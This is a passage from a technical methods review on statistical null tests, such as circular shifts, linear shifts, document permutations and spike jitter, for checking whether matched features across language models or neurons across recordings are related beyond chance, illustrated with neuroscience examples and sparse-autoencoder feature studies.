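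A circular shift test requires more than ordinary stationarity, because the shift makes the last and first tokens of the text neighbours even though nothing in the original made them similar. If the sequence drifts slowly, the shift introduces a jump where they meet.

*Rigorous and flexible statistical tests for correlations* (Yuan, 2023) reports simulations of two unrelated nerve cells in which a circular-shift test at the 5 percent level gave false positives 41 percent of the time. Trimming the sequences so that the end resembled the beginning reduced the rate to 5 percent.

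Trimming does not always work. Yuan simulated unrelated waves with a period of 35 steps and cut off everything below a threshold, which hid much of each cycle. The trimming procedure then often failed to leave a whole number of periods, and the false positive rate rose above 5 percent. The rate stayed at 5 percent in the runs where the trimmed length was a multiple of 35.

A single break in millions of tokens should matter little if the dependence fades within a few hundred. Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2026), in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection*, make this precise with a mixing coefficient β(τ). It measures how far the parts of a sequence on either side of a gap of τ steps are from being independent, as the largest resulting error in the probability of any event. For stationary, independent sequences, they prove that a circular-shift test at level α has a false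 positive rate of at most

α + 2βA(τ) + 2βB(τ)

This holds if the observed score must exceed the shifted scores by a margin ε, and if replacing τ consecutive values in each sequence changes the score by at most ε/4. In their simulations, the margin made no noticeable difference.

The condition on the score is reasonable for features that fire in many places. It fails for a feature with a single episode, because replacing that episode can change the correlation from 1 to 0, and the theorem then gives no useful guarantee.

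Liang and colleagues also tested circular shifts on share prices. They paired 100 trading days of Nvidia's price with 100 days of AMD's from an independently chosen period, and repeated this 10,000 times. The test produced far too many false positives for prices, which can drift in one direction for the whole 100 days. For daily returns, which are much less persistent, the false positive rate was about right.

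The material in a text corpus can change slowly, like a drifting price, for instance when all the computer code comes first and all the prose last. Putting the documents in the same random order for both models removes such trends.

### Small shifts and neighbouring shifts

Shifting a twenty-token episode by one token barely moves it. If two features match, the smallest shifts therefore give scores nearly as high as the unshifted score. On short recordings, this can distort the whole null distribution. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* reports that, for five-second windows of speech and brain activity, the null distribution had a mean above zero and a second peak at high correlations.

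Requiring a minimum shift loses the guarantee because the remaining shifts do not form a group, since two large shifts can combine into a small one. Yuan constructed an extreme case with two unrelated sequences, each a regular signal that alternates between clear and noisy stretches with a period of 950 steps. The test used only shifts of 451 to 500 steps in either direction, without wrap-around. At a nominal level of 5 percent, it found a relation in 43 percent of trials. These shifts were all about half a period long, so whenever the clear stretches of the two sequences happened to line up, every null score was computed with them misaligned. Liang and colleagues leave open whether any guarantee survives a minimum shift under their conditions.

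In a long corpus, there is little need to exclude short shifts. If a match persists for 50 tokens in either direction, only about 100 of 5 million shifts are affected. Keeping these shifts barely affects a test at the 5 percent level, but it prevents p from falling much below 0.00002. That is too high for a Bonferroni correction over 98,304 features, so the researcher would have to compare each feature with the largest score across all features, as described for document permutations.

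Neighbouring shifts also give nearly the same null score. For two unrelated features with autocorrelation 0.9^k at lag k, the null scores from shifts h tokens apart have a correlation of

0.9^h × (1 + 0.105 h)

The correlation between the results of two shifts is 0.99 when the shifts are one token apart, 0.71 when they are ten apart and 0.03 when they are fifty apart. A thousand consecutive shifts therefore contain about as much information as a few dozen well-separated ones. The researcher should draw shifts from the whole length of the text, which has to be long enough to provide the required number of independent shifts. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations* calculates that 100 independent shifts of a speech signal whose autocorrelation lasts about 2.5 seconds require at least 4.25 minutes of recording. By the same reasoning, 100 independent shifts of features that stay correlated for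 50 tokens require more than 5,000 tokens of text.

### Scoring every shift at once

For one pair of features, a Fourier transform gives the scores at all n shifts together. With standardized activations x and y, the score at shift d is

r(d) = (1/n) × the sum over t of x(t) y((t − d) mod n)

Computing this separately for every d takes n² multiplications. The faster method has three steps:

1. Transform x and y, which expresses each sequence as a sum of waves with one complex coefficient per frequency.
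2. At each frequency, multiply x's coefficient by the complex conjugate of y's.
3. Transform the products back and divide by n. Entry d of the result is r(d).

The fast Fourier transform needs a number of operations proportional to n log n, which for 5 million tokens is roughly half a billion per transform, compared with 25 trillion multiplications for the direct method. To find the best null score of one feature at every shift, the researcher transforms each of B's features once, combines it with A's feature, and keeps the highest value so far at each shift d. With 98,304 candidates, testing all 5 million shifts takes only about a hundred times as much computation as testing one.

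Sparse features allow a simpler method. If A's feature fires on 200 tokens and B's on 300, there are 60,000 pairs of active tokens, and each pair coincides at exactly one shift. The researcher finds the difference in position for each pair, then sums the products of the activations over all pairs with the same difference. At any shift that doesn't match one of these differences, the two features are never active on the same token.

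### Shifts without wrap-around

*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) avoids the wrap by removing N steps from each end of A's sequence. A window as long as the remaining section then slides along B's sequence, from N steps before the aligned position to N steps after it. This gives 2N + 1 scores, including the unshifted one. Let m be the number of scores at least as large as the unshifted score, counting that score itself.

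If all 2N + 1 positions were equally likely to hold the largest score, the chance that the unshifted score is among the top M would be M/(2N + 1). But the shifts have no wrap and form no group, so this can be wrong. Harris proves instead that if the sequences are independent and B's is stationary,

P(m ≤ M) ≤ M/(N + 1)

For the proof, we suppose that B's sequence continues indefinitely and call a shift a local winner if its score is among the top M within N steps on either side. Any N + 1 consecutive shifts contain at most M local winners. If there were more, the lowest-scoring one would have more than M scores at least as large as its own within N steps, counting itself, so it would not be a local winner. Under stationarity, every shift has the same chance of being a local winner, so that chance is at most M/(N + 1).

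No smaller bound holds for all stationary sequences. The stricter requirement reduces the test's power, but the test then allows any dependence within the sequences, however long it lasts.

With N = 19, a test at the 5 percent level rejects only if the unshifted score is higher than all 38 shifted scores. Harris simulated pairs of on-off sequences of 300 steps, with each sequence switching to a random state with probability 0.1 at every step. The test rejected 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs, well below the permitted 50. When the two sequences also switched jointly to a common state, it rejected 869 of 1,000.

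*A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (2024), by Alex Yuan and Wenying Shou, presents the same test, which they devised independently and call the truncated time-shift test. If r is the number of steps removed from each end and B is the number of scores at least as large as the unshifted one, the test rejects when B/(r + 1) is at most α. They simulated unrelated sequences from eight systems that were stationary or probably stationary. Their test's false positive rate never exceeded 5 percent, while every alternative they tried, including circular shifts with matched ends, exceeded it in at least one system. Their test had lower power than the alternatives in several simulations.

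Both proofs hold for any score and any kind of data at each time step. The score can therefore be the best correlation between A's feature and any feature of B, so the guarantee covers a best-match search.

Correcting for many features of A greatly reduces the number of tokens left for the correlation. A Bonferroni correction for 98,304 separate tests requires N to be nearly two million. Removing that many tokens from each end of a 5-million-token corpus leaves only about one million.

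The test also requires the score to peak at a shift of exactly zero. If model B's feature consistently fires one token after model A's, the score is highest at a shift of one, and a test with N = 19 cannot reject the null hypothesis. Yuan and Shou recommend shifting one sequence by the expected delay beforehand, but the delay must come from other data, because a researcher who picks the delay with the highest score and tests it on the same text will always find a relation.

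### Single coincidences of rare features

A feature may fire so rarely that a correlation over the whole corpus is a poor summary. We then need to judge whether a single coincidence at a particular token is surprising. Physicists searching for gravitational waves face the same problem when two distant detectors respond at nearly the same time.

Liang and colleagues score the evidence at time t with any function of the two sequences in a short window starting at t. They compare this score with the score for every pair of windows, one starting at time i in the first sequence and one at time j in the second. The p-value is the share of pairs (i, j) that score at least as high as the observed pair (t, t).

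For two on-off features and windows of one token, the p-value of a token on which both fire is the product of their firing rates. If A's feature fires on 200 of 100,000 tokens and B's on 300, the p-value is 0.002 × 0.003 = 0.000006.

If both sequences are stationary and independent, the chance of a p-value of α or less at time t is at most α divided by

(distance from t to the nearer end of the text / length of the text)²

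In the middle of the text this is α/(1/4), or 4α. The bound holds for any amount of autocorrelation, and a false positive rate of about 4α does occur for some specially constructed sequences. Near the ends, the bound becomes useless. A second theorem applies at every position but requires the dependence to fade. For one-token windows in a text of T tokens, the false positive rate is at most

α + 4τ/T + 2βA(τ) + 2βB(τ)

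With T = 5 million and τ = 1,000, the second term is 0.0008. That is small compared with 0.05 but far too large for a test that must correct for thousands of features.

We don't know in advance at which token two features will coincide, so the test must also correct for searching the text. If we search the middle half of 5 million tokens, the bound averages 8α, and a false positive rate of 5 percent requires a p-value below 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. One shared token meets this threshold if the product of the two firing counts is at most 62,500, for example if each feature fires on no more than 250 tokens.

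This holds even if the firings are heavily clustered, but only for a pair chosen in advance. If the pair was found by searching 100,000 candidates, one shared token could never pass the test. Further evidence would be needed, such as the strength of both activations or the number of tokens shared within a longer window.

### Shifts on a corpus of documents

Most corpora for feature matching consist of many documents laid end to end, and an arbitrary shift ignores where they begin. It may pair the first token of one of B's documents with the four-hundredth token of one of A's. This makes the test misleading in the earlier example, where two features had a correlation of 0.71 that came only from the first token of every 1,000-token document. Only one shift in 1,000 lines the first tokens up again, so p is at most about 0.001, and the match looks like agreement about content.

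If every context has L tokens, the researcher can restrict the shifts to multiples of L. First tokens are then always paired with first tokens, and the null distribution is centred on 0.71. If each of the D documents supplies one context, such a shift permutes the documents but can produce only D of the D! possible orders. Wrapping the end of the sequence around to the start does no harm, because the join falls between two documents, where a break is normal.

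For independent documents, free permutation is better than circular shifting. It is exact under the same assumption and allows many more reorderings, whereas 5,000 documents have only 5,000 circular shifts, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.0002.

Shifts by whole contexts are more useful when neighbouring contexts are related, as in the chapters of a book or the files of a software project. In the earlier example of articles with five contexts each, permuting the contexts separately led a nominal 5 percent test to reject the null for about 22 percent of unrelated pairs. Shifting by whole contexts reduces this to about 9 percent, since most contexts stay next to others from the same article. The rate is still above 5 percent because four shifts in five split each of A's articles across two of B's. Shifting only by multiples of five contexts removes this excess.

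Rotating each document's activations by a separate random amount, wrapping around within the document, tests a narrower claim. This keeps each document's average activations, which reflect its topic and language, as the within-document shuffle does. It also keeps runs of active tokens together, which the shuffle breaks up, so the spread of null scores is more realistic for features that stay active over many consecutive tokens.

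The drawback is that shifting puts a break in every document and can move activations from the start of a document to its middle. Lubana and colleagues found that the dependence between activations changes along a text, so circular stationarity does not hold within documents. Two features that respond only to position could pass this test.

Harris's method reduces both problems. The researcher shifts B's activations by the same small amount in every document, without wrapping, and computes one correlation over all documents. The bound applies because the value at each time step can be any kind of object, including the activations at one position in every document. With contexts of 1,024 tokens and N = 19, the correlation still uses about 985 tokens of each context. Leaving out the first token beforehand is wise, because its extreme activations would otherwise enter the correlation at the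 largest shift in one direction.

A test that uses short circular shifts checks whether two features' activations align to within a few tokens. Two features that track the topic of a passage match almost as well when one is shifted ten tokens later, so they will often fail the test even though they are related.

### Circular shifts applied to neural networks

A search of recent papers found no study that uses circular shifts when matching features between language models. Ognev and colleagues' random pairings permute features but keep the time order unchanged. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) compares language models with brain recordings and includes a circular shift among its controls to rule out slow trends as an explanation.

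The closest application to pairs of networks is by Waehner and colleagues, who compared 14 electroencephalography (EEG) models from five families. EEG records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The data came from six people who watched ten episodes of a television series, about three hours in all, and the model comparison used 1,080 ten-second windows.

For each pair of models, Waehner and colleagues computed the similarity between every layer of one and every layer of the other and kept the highest score. They then repeated this for all 1,079 nonzero shifts, rotating the activation sequences in every layer of the second model by the same amount. Because they tested every shift, the p-value involves no random sampling and cannot fall below 1/1,080. They describe the test's assumption as approximate circular stationarity.

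All 78 pairs of models from different families exceeded the null at the 5 percent level on nearest-neighbour overlap, and 75 did on linear CKA. If no models were related, about four pairs would have passed by chance on each measure. The result is unsurprising because every model processed the same recordings, but it shows that shared smoothness over time does not fully explain the similarity.

The shifts were more informative about the effect of model size. Waehner and colleagues also compared an EEG family called FEMBA with DINOv2, a family of vision models given frames from the series. The nearest-neighbour overlap rose with the size of the FEMBA model, but the average score under circular shifts rose about as fast, and the excess over it did not grow consistently. The increase in overlap alone therefore does not show that larger models converge. They found a similar pattern when comparing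 vision and language models with brain scans, and attribute it to larger models picking up more of the slow changes in the data.

Feature matching could produce the same illusion. Features in deeper layers of language models stay active longer, so their best match scores would rise with depth even if the features were unrelated.

An arbitrary shift of these recordings has the same weakness as an arbitrary shift of concatenated documents. It misaligns the starts of the ten episodes, so anything that recurs at the same point in every episode could be mistaken for agreement about content. Shifting by whole episodes would prevent this, but with ten episodes no p-value could be below 0.1.

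## How shift and shuffle tests have performed on brain recordings

Neuroscientists use shift and shuffle tests to check whether a cell's firing is related to variables such as a stimulus, a movement or an expected reward. Unrelated signals often correlate because firing rates and many of the things an animal experiences drift slowly. Several groups have evaluated each test by applying it to unrelated signals and comparing its false positive rate with the expected rate.

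### Neurons and unrelated rewards

An animal that chooses repeatedly between two actions learns roughly how much reward to expect from each. Learning theorists call this expectation the action value. In the usual model, each trial changes the value of the chosen action:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The constant α sets the speed of learning. Earlier studies had found that the firing of 10 to 40 percent of neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, correlated with the value of exactly one action, and had concluded that these neurons represent action values.

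Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tried this method on action values unrelated to the recordings. They simulated a learner in four blocks of trials, each with its own reward probabilities, such as 0.1 for action 1 and 0.5 for action 2. From the learner's choices and rewards, they estimated both action values on every trial, and paired them with real recordings from other experiments. They then regressed each neuron's spike count, the number of nerve impulses in a trial, on both values. A neuron passed if exactly one coefficient was significant at the 5 percent level. With independent trials, 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 percent of neurons would pass by chance.

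Thirty-six percent of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex passed, as did 23 percent of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats. In a third set, from two deep regions of the rat brain, 43 percent passed. Those rats were learning about rewards, but not about the simulated ones. The 23 percent figure is the least certain of the three because it represents only nine neurons.

Simulated neurons whose rates drifted in a random walk passed in 42 percent of cases, as did simulated neurons whose rates really followed an action value. Neither doubling the number of blocks nor applying two corrections from earlier studies helped. One correction shuffled spike counts within each block, and the other added the neuron's previous spike counts to the regression, but neither removed all the dependence between trials.

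Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's solution resembles a document permutation, with whole sessions in place of documents. A neuron passes only if its firing correlates unusually strongly with the action values of its own session, compared with those of other sessions. Random-walk neurons then passed at about the chance rate. The share of true action-value neurons that passed also fell, from 42 to 29 percent, so the test lost some power. When they reanalysed the third set of recordings with the action values from the rats' own sessions, the share of neurons passing at the 1 percent level fell from 32 percent to 3.6 percent. Chance alone would give about 2 percent.

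Another solution is to change the experiment so that reward probabilities are independent from trial to trial, by marking them with coloured cues shown in random order. In simulations, regressing on these probabilities correctly detected 59 percent of true action-value neurons and wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of random-walk neurons. Regressing on the estimated action values instead brought back the false positives, because the estimates carry over between trials. These results fit the rule that only one of the two sequences needs to be exchangeable.

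### Neurons and the price of Bitcoin

Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, used a larger data set and a more obviously unrelated signal. Meijer correlated the minute-by-minute firing rates of 40,010 neurons, recorded by the Allen Institute in 58 mice, with cryptocurrency prices during the same minutes. At the 5 percent level, 70.5 percent of the neurons correlated with Bitcoin and 68.8 percent with Ethereum. About a third of them remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. When random numbers replaced the price, 4.9 percent of neurons passed, close to the 5 percent expected when one sequence has no autocorrelation.

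| Test | Neurons significant at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|
| Ordinary correlation test, Bitcoin | 70.5 percent |
| Shuffled prices | 41.5 percent |
| Prices from 1,000 other periods | 5.6 percent |
| Prices shifted within the recording, without wrap-around | 4.2 percent |

Shuffling probably did no better than the ordinary test, despite its lower figure. Both rely on a variance of about 1/n, so they should agree if they count the same correlations. The ordinary test counts strong correlations in either direction, and a test that counts only positive ones would find slightly more than half as many, which is close to what Meijer reports.

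The difference between 5.6 and 4.2 percent means little, because neurons recorded together are compared with the same stretch of prices and the 40,010 results are therefore far from independent. Filtering out the slow trend in the price greatly reduced the number of significant neurons, while filtering out faster fluctuations slightly increased it. Autocorrelation at long lags thus caused most of the spurious results here, as it can for features that follow a document's subject.

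### Ten methods on simulated drift

Harris, in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (2020, revised 2021), compared ten methods on simulated recordings of ten cells over sessions of 200 trials. Each cell's firing rate moved to a new level about twice per session, at random times, on top of slow noise. The behavioural variable was either a block label that switched every 50 to 70 trials or a continuous signal that drifted like the cells. A regression predicted this variable from the ten cells. The ordinary significance test found a relationship in all 1,000 simulations, although no relationship existed in any of them.

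Real recordings can behave like this for mechanical reasons. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of an electrode that drifts and loses a neuron after the first 100 trials. If those trials happen to form one block, the neuron seems to respond to the block.

For Harris, two time series are correlated only if the relation holds across repetitions of the whole experiment. Predicting one from the other within a single session is not enough. Three methods came out best:

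1. Pseudosessions. The experimenter generates the behavioural variable again by the same random rules and recomputes the score. This works only for variables that the experimenter randomized in the first place.
2. Session permutation. The researcher pairs the neurons of one session with the behaviour of another. At least five sessions are necessary, which give 120 orders. Shared trends across sessions can still mislead, for instance if recording quality and the animal's performance both decline from day to day.
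3. The linear shift, which is Harris's shift test without wrap-around, described earlier.

Harris also tested cross-validation, in which a model fitted to some trials predicts the others. Slow drift makes neighbouring trials so alike that the predictions succeed even when the relation is due to chance, although many researchers trust cross-validation to expose such relations.

| Method | False positives, block label | False positives, continuous signal |
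|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression test | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Cross-validation, random trials held out | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Cross-validation, runs of trials held out | 54 percent | 92 percent |
| Predicting later trials from earlier ones | 1 percent | 61 percent |
| Linear shift | 2.7 percent | 2.9 percent |

When there was a real relation, the linear shift test detected it in every simulation that used the block label and in 89 percent of those that used the continuous signal.

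Circular shifts produced far more false positives than linear ones, because the jump where the end of the recording met its beginning made the shifted activity worse at predicting behaviour. Phase scrambling had a similar problem. It uses a Fourier transform to split a sequence into waves, gives each wave a random starting point without changing its strength, and adds the waves back together. The result has the same circular autocorrelation as the original, but its end always joins smoothly onto its beginning, unlike the end of a drifting signal.

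Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, found no such problem with phase scrambling. They simulated neurons with an underlying rate of

x(t) = 0.8 x(t − 1) + noise

and drew random spike counts from it, choosing 0.8 to match the firing rates and lag-1 autocorrelation of their real recordings. They then tested these neurons against real behaviour. The ordinary test gave just over 10 percent false positives where 5 percent was correct. Shuffling within blocks reduced the excess without removing it. Session permutation, pseudosessions and two versions of phase scrambling all gave about 5 percent.

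In Shin and colleagues' simulation, the dependence falls below 0.01 after 21 trials, in sessions of about 160 trials, while in Harris's it lasts the whole session. A long corpus in random document order is closer to Shin and colleagues' simulation. But that simulation may understate the slow drift in real neurons, because matching the lag-1 autocorrelation does not guarantee a match at longer lags.

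They then applied the four methods to recordings from eight regions of the rat brain, in reply to Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein. Action-value signals remained significant in every region but one under pseudosessions and both kinds of phase scrambling. Fewer were significant under session permutation, though still more than chance in several regions, including parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues suspect session permutation was too strict. Their sessions all had blocks of about 40 trials, and the better side switched with each block. Action values from two sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together or in opposition, which raised the null scores of neurons that really tracked action values. Documents written to a common template could make a document permutation too strict in the same way.

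### A null for each kind of variable

Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, analysed recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories of the International Brain Laboratory. A mouse saw a pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. In blocks of 20 to 100 trials, the pattern appeared on one side 80 percent of the time. The team chose the null for each variable based on what they knew about the variable's origin.

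| Variable | What replaces the real sequence |
|---|---|
| Side of the pattern | New sequences generated by the experiment's own rules |
| Choice and reward | Sequences from a model of the mouse's decisions, fitted to each session |
| Speed and velocity of the wheel | Real sequences from other mice |
| Movements of the nose, paws, pupils and tongue, compared with single neurons | The same recording, shifted by up to one second without wrap-around |
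| Side, choice and reward, compared with single neurons | The same trials, with labels shuffled within each block |

The first three nulls keep whole sequences intact. Meshulam and colleagues used them to judge how well groups of neurons predicted each variable. They cross-validated these predictions on randomly chosen trials, which Harris found useless as a safeguard against drift. But they cross-validated every null sequence the same way, so drift inflated the null scores as well.

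The nulls for single neurons are weaker. Shuffling within blocks failed in Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's tests, and Meshulam and colleagues say only that it reduces the dependence. Meshulam and colleagues partly compensate with a stricter threshold, requiring p below 0.001 in one test and below 0.05 in another. Their shift test accepts a neuron if the unshifted correlation is among the two strongest of 41. The false positive rate would be 4.9 percent if all positions were equally likely, but Harris's theorem guarantees only that it is at most 2/21, or 9.5 percent.

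For one further analysis they found no convenient null, and reported effect sizes without any claim of significance.

Circular shifts are also still used. Pospelov (2026) builds them into software for screening every neuron against every behavioural variable in calcium imaging, which records a slow fluorescent signal from each neuron.

### Moving spikes within short windows

Two cells may fire within a millisecond of each other because one drives the other, or because both are more active at that moment. Interval jitter helps separate these explanations. Amarasingham and colleagues divide the recording into fixed windows, for example of 20 milliseconds, and move each spike to a random place within its window, which keeps the number of spikes in each window the same. They then compare the number of near-simultaneous spikes in the real data with the numbers after 10,000 jitters. The null hypothesis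 is that, given the number of spikes in every window, all placements within the windows are equally likely.

They illustrate the need for this with two simulated cells over 100 one-second trials. In each trial, the cells shared a new, randomly varying firing rate but were otherwise independent. The cells produced 575 pairs of spikes within a millisecond of each other. Shuffling the trials correctly rejected independence, because the cells shared a firing rate, but that result is not evidence of millisecond timing. Jitter preserves slow changes in rate and tests only for agreement on a finer timescale.

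*A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony* describes a variant that moves each spike by a random amount around its original position. Moves of up to τ in either direction destroy coincidences due to interactions faster than 2τ. Fixed windows have a mathematical advantage over windows centred on the spikes, because the set of possible arrangements stays the same whichever one we start from, instead of changing with each move.

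The equivalent for tokens is to cut each document into windows of, say, 20 tokens and permute model B's rows within each window, using the same permutation for all features. Each feature keeps its average activation in every window. A match above this null means the two features are more similar than their window averages can explain, for instance because they activate on the same words within a passage.

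This shuffle, like any other, is too lenient for features that stay on for several tokens. Suppose two unrelated features each fire in one run of four tokens, placed at random in the same 20-token window. The probability that their runs coincide exactly is 1/17. After the shuffle, the probability that all four active tokens coincide is only 1/4,845. Small shifts without wrap-around test for similar precision and keep the runs whole.

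### Four nulls for one correlation

In August 2026, Simon Geirnaert and colleagues compared four nulls on the same data in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*. Scalp electrodes recorded the brain activity of 121 participants as they listened to an 876-second story. From these recordings, a linear decoder reconstructed features of the speech, such as the envelope, which tracks its changing loudness. The score was the correlation between the reconstructed and real envelopes in five-second windows. At eight samples per second, each correlation used only 40 samples.

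All four nulls keep the decoder's reconstruction and replace the real envelope.

| Null | Replacement | Resulting distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffling | The same samples in random order | By far the narrowest, centred on zero |
| Circular shifting | The same envelope, rotated | Broad, with a non-zero mean and a second bump at high correlations |
| Phase scrambling | A new signal with the same mix of frequencies | Broad and smooth |
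| Misalignment | The real envelope from another part of the story | A single peak, without the second bump |

Unlike the tests with cryptocurrency prices, this comparison has no known right answer, so Geirnaert and colleagues judge each null by the hypothesis it tests. Shuffling tests whether the brain follows a signal with no structure in time, but speech has such structure. The resulting null distribution is narrow, which makes the test too lenient.

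Phase scrambling assumes that the signal is a stationary Gaussian process, which is fully described by its mix of frequencies. It removes the sudden onsets of sounds and words. It would distort sparse features more, because a feature active for a single run of 50 tokens would become a faint, continuous fluctuation over the whole corpus. The match score would have the same variance as under circular shifts, but high scores would almost disappear. A phase-scrambled null would therefore make a correlation of 0.5 look impossible, even though unrelated features of this kind often reach it in the earlier example.

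Geirnaert and colleagues use misalignment, which replaces the original speech with segments from elsewhere in the story. Because these segments are real speech, their statistics vary as they do in natural speech. The method assumes that the material is similar throughout the story and that the replacement segments are far enough from the original to be unrelated to it. The second assumption can fail in recordings of blood oxygen in the brain, where the signal changes so slowly that even misaligned segments produce spurious correlations.

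They object to circular shifts partly because short windows allow too few independent shifts. This problem matters little for a long recording. The full story allows roughly 350 well-separated shifts, and five million tokens allow about 100,000 for features that stay correlated for 50 tokens.

The non-zero mean is also avoidable. The correlations average exactly zero over all rotations of one window, so the mean can differ from zero only if the procedure uses some shifts more often than others or rotates a longer stretch of data than it correlates.

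Their other objection, which is true of a single window, is that rotation keeps the same mix of frequencies, so the test measures only alignment and not whether the brain follows this speech better than other speech. But if we rotate the whole story and then cut it into windows, each reconstruction is compared with a real envelope from elsewhere in the story. This is misalignment, except at the join between the story's end and its beginning. Rotation and misalignment differ greatly on five seconds of speech and hardly at all on a long recording of uniform material.

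The choice of null also changed which speech feature looked best. An envelope restricted to 1 to 1.1 hertz had some of the highest raw correlations, although it contains almost no information about the words. Its chance correlations were also high, so far fewer of its windows were significant.

To save computation, Geirnaert and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the transformed null scores

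z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

and estimate its variance from the misaligned segments. With 1,000 null scores, the true error rate of a 5 percent test was off by 0.32 percentage points on average. This is an attractive shortcut for features that fire often. For rare features and very small p-values it would repeat the mistake of the normal approximation described earlier.

### What carries over to text

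The test on unrelated data is the most useful method to borrow for language models. A researcher can run model A on one set of documents and model B on another, pair the documents arbitrarily, and treat each pair as if both models had processed the same text. Every match is then due to chance, but the activation sequences keep their real autocorrelation. If the full procedure, including the best-match search, gives p-values of 0.05 or less for much more than 5 percent of A's features, the null is too lenient.

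Features tested on the same documents are affected by the same chance correlations, just as Meijer's neurons were all compared with the same prices, so the check needs many fresh pairs of document sets. If the false-positive rate for a single feature is 5 percent, 400 repetitions estimate it with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a rate of 30 percent, but not to verify the tiny p-values that a Bonferroni correction requires.

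A trained model has no equivalent of electrode drift because its weights are fixed, and putting the documents in random order removes slow trends across the corpus. The same features can also be measured on any number of new texts, whereas neuroscientists often cannot find the same cells again. Harris notes that when they cannot, session permutation can show only that the recorded population as a whole follows the behaviour. In language models, the equivalent test works for each feature, with thousands of documents instead of five sessions.

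Geirnaert and colleagues' rule that a null must have a mean of zero does not apply to every test on text. The earlier null from permuting French documents among themselves is a counterexample.

New documents also provide something close to a pseudosession: the researcher keeps A's activations on the original documents and runs B on new ones from the same source, repeating this as often as the budget allows. For the rarest features, a single shared document is still no stronger evidence than before. A larger corpus helps by giving both features more chances to fire together.

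Fresh text is more useful for separating the search from the test. A researcher can find the best match for each feature on one set of documents, then test only that pair on another. The null test then doesn't have to repeat a search through 100,000 candidates, although testing many features of model A still requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

Text that a model writes itself needs more care, because later tokens depend on the model's earlier output. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) addresses a similar problem in experiments where the stimulus depends on the subject's responses. In one task, a stimulus appears only after the subject has stopped pressing a button for a random interval. To build the null, the test redraws each interval only from the range that would have led to the same presses and rewards. At the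 5 percent level, it wrongly rejected the null for 48 of 1,000 simulated subjects with one strategy that ignored the stimulus and 45 of 1,000 with another, and it detected 997 of 1,000 who used the stimulus. A simpler method works for conversations with a language model if they are independent of one another. The researcher can permute whole conversations, however strongly each depends on its own past.

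## What a match above these nulls does and does not show

Document permutations and circular shifts test whether two features' activations are related at all. But two models run on the same text will respond to some of the same things in it, so rejecting "no relation" is weak evidence that they learned the same feature.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this problem using image networks in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two effectively random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one, then compared their first layers on 20 images using CKA, the global similarity measure described earlier. These two networks scored 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for the trained network and a version fine-tuned on similar images. Similar images produce similar activations even in a random first layer, so the score mostly reflected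 similarities among the images.

### Two features that fire on "the"

Suppose "the" makes up 5 percent of a corpus of 5 million tokens. A feature of model A fires on half of its occurrences and nowhere else, and so does a feature of model B, but the two halves have nothing to do with each other. Each feature is then active on 2.5 percent of the tokens, and both are active on 1.25 percent, so

r = (0.0125 − 0.025²) / (0.025 × 0.975) = 0.49

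Token shuffles, document permutations and circular shifts all pair most occurrences of "the" with other words, so the null scores are close to zero. The observed score is about a thousand standard deviations above the token-shuffle null. The other two nulls are hardly wider, because these features fire on scattered tokens. But the models' features have only the word in common, and differ in which occurrences of it they fire on.

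If both features fired on every "the", their correlation would be 1, but even that might not reflect much learning. An untrained language model already gives each token its own vector, so an SAE trained on its activations could find a direction for "the".

The number of such features depends on the definition. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for SAE features whose strongest activations fall mostly on one word. Of 294,912 features in GPT-2 Small, 364 met their strict criteria, 91 percent of them in the first layer. Looser thresholds that also admitted word fragments raised the count to 7,171.

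Features that respond to a few tokens are much more common. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) estimates that 35 to 45 percent of features in the same family of SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70 percent reconstruct common pairs of tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30 to 78 percent of top-ranked features have more than half of their total activation on 30 tokens.

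Token identity doesn't explain every reproducible feature, though. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different random seeds. The features that reappeared in nearly every run ranged from single words to concepts that can be worded in many ways. Those that almost never reappeared were more often tied to word fragments or punctuation. All these SAEs were trained on the same model, so the result is only indirect evidence about matches between models.

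### Why the weaker nulls are still needed

The objection concerns what it means for a match to pass the document permutation test, but a match that fails has not even been shown to exceed chance. Rare features may well match by chance. In the earlier example of features with a single run of 50 tokens, unrelated features reached a best match of 0.5 about 64 percent of the time. A researcher who skipped the document permutation and asked whether such a match reflects words or meaning would be trying to explain a coincidence.

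Researchers can also use these nulls to set the zero point of the score, as Gröger and colleagues do in their calibration, and so judge whether a best match of 0.1 is high.

For features that fire often, the p-value is not very informative. A feature for capitalized words differs from one for the first word of a sentence, but the two overlap, and on millions of tokens even a slight overlap is highly statistically significant. The size of the score, compared with what a simpler explanation would produce, is more informative.

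### Permuting among occurrences of the same token

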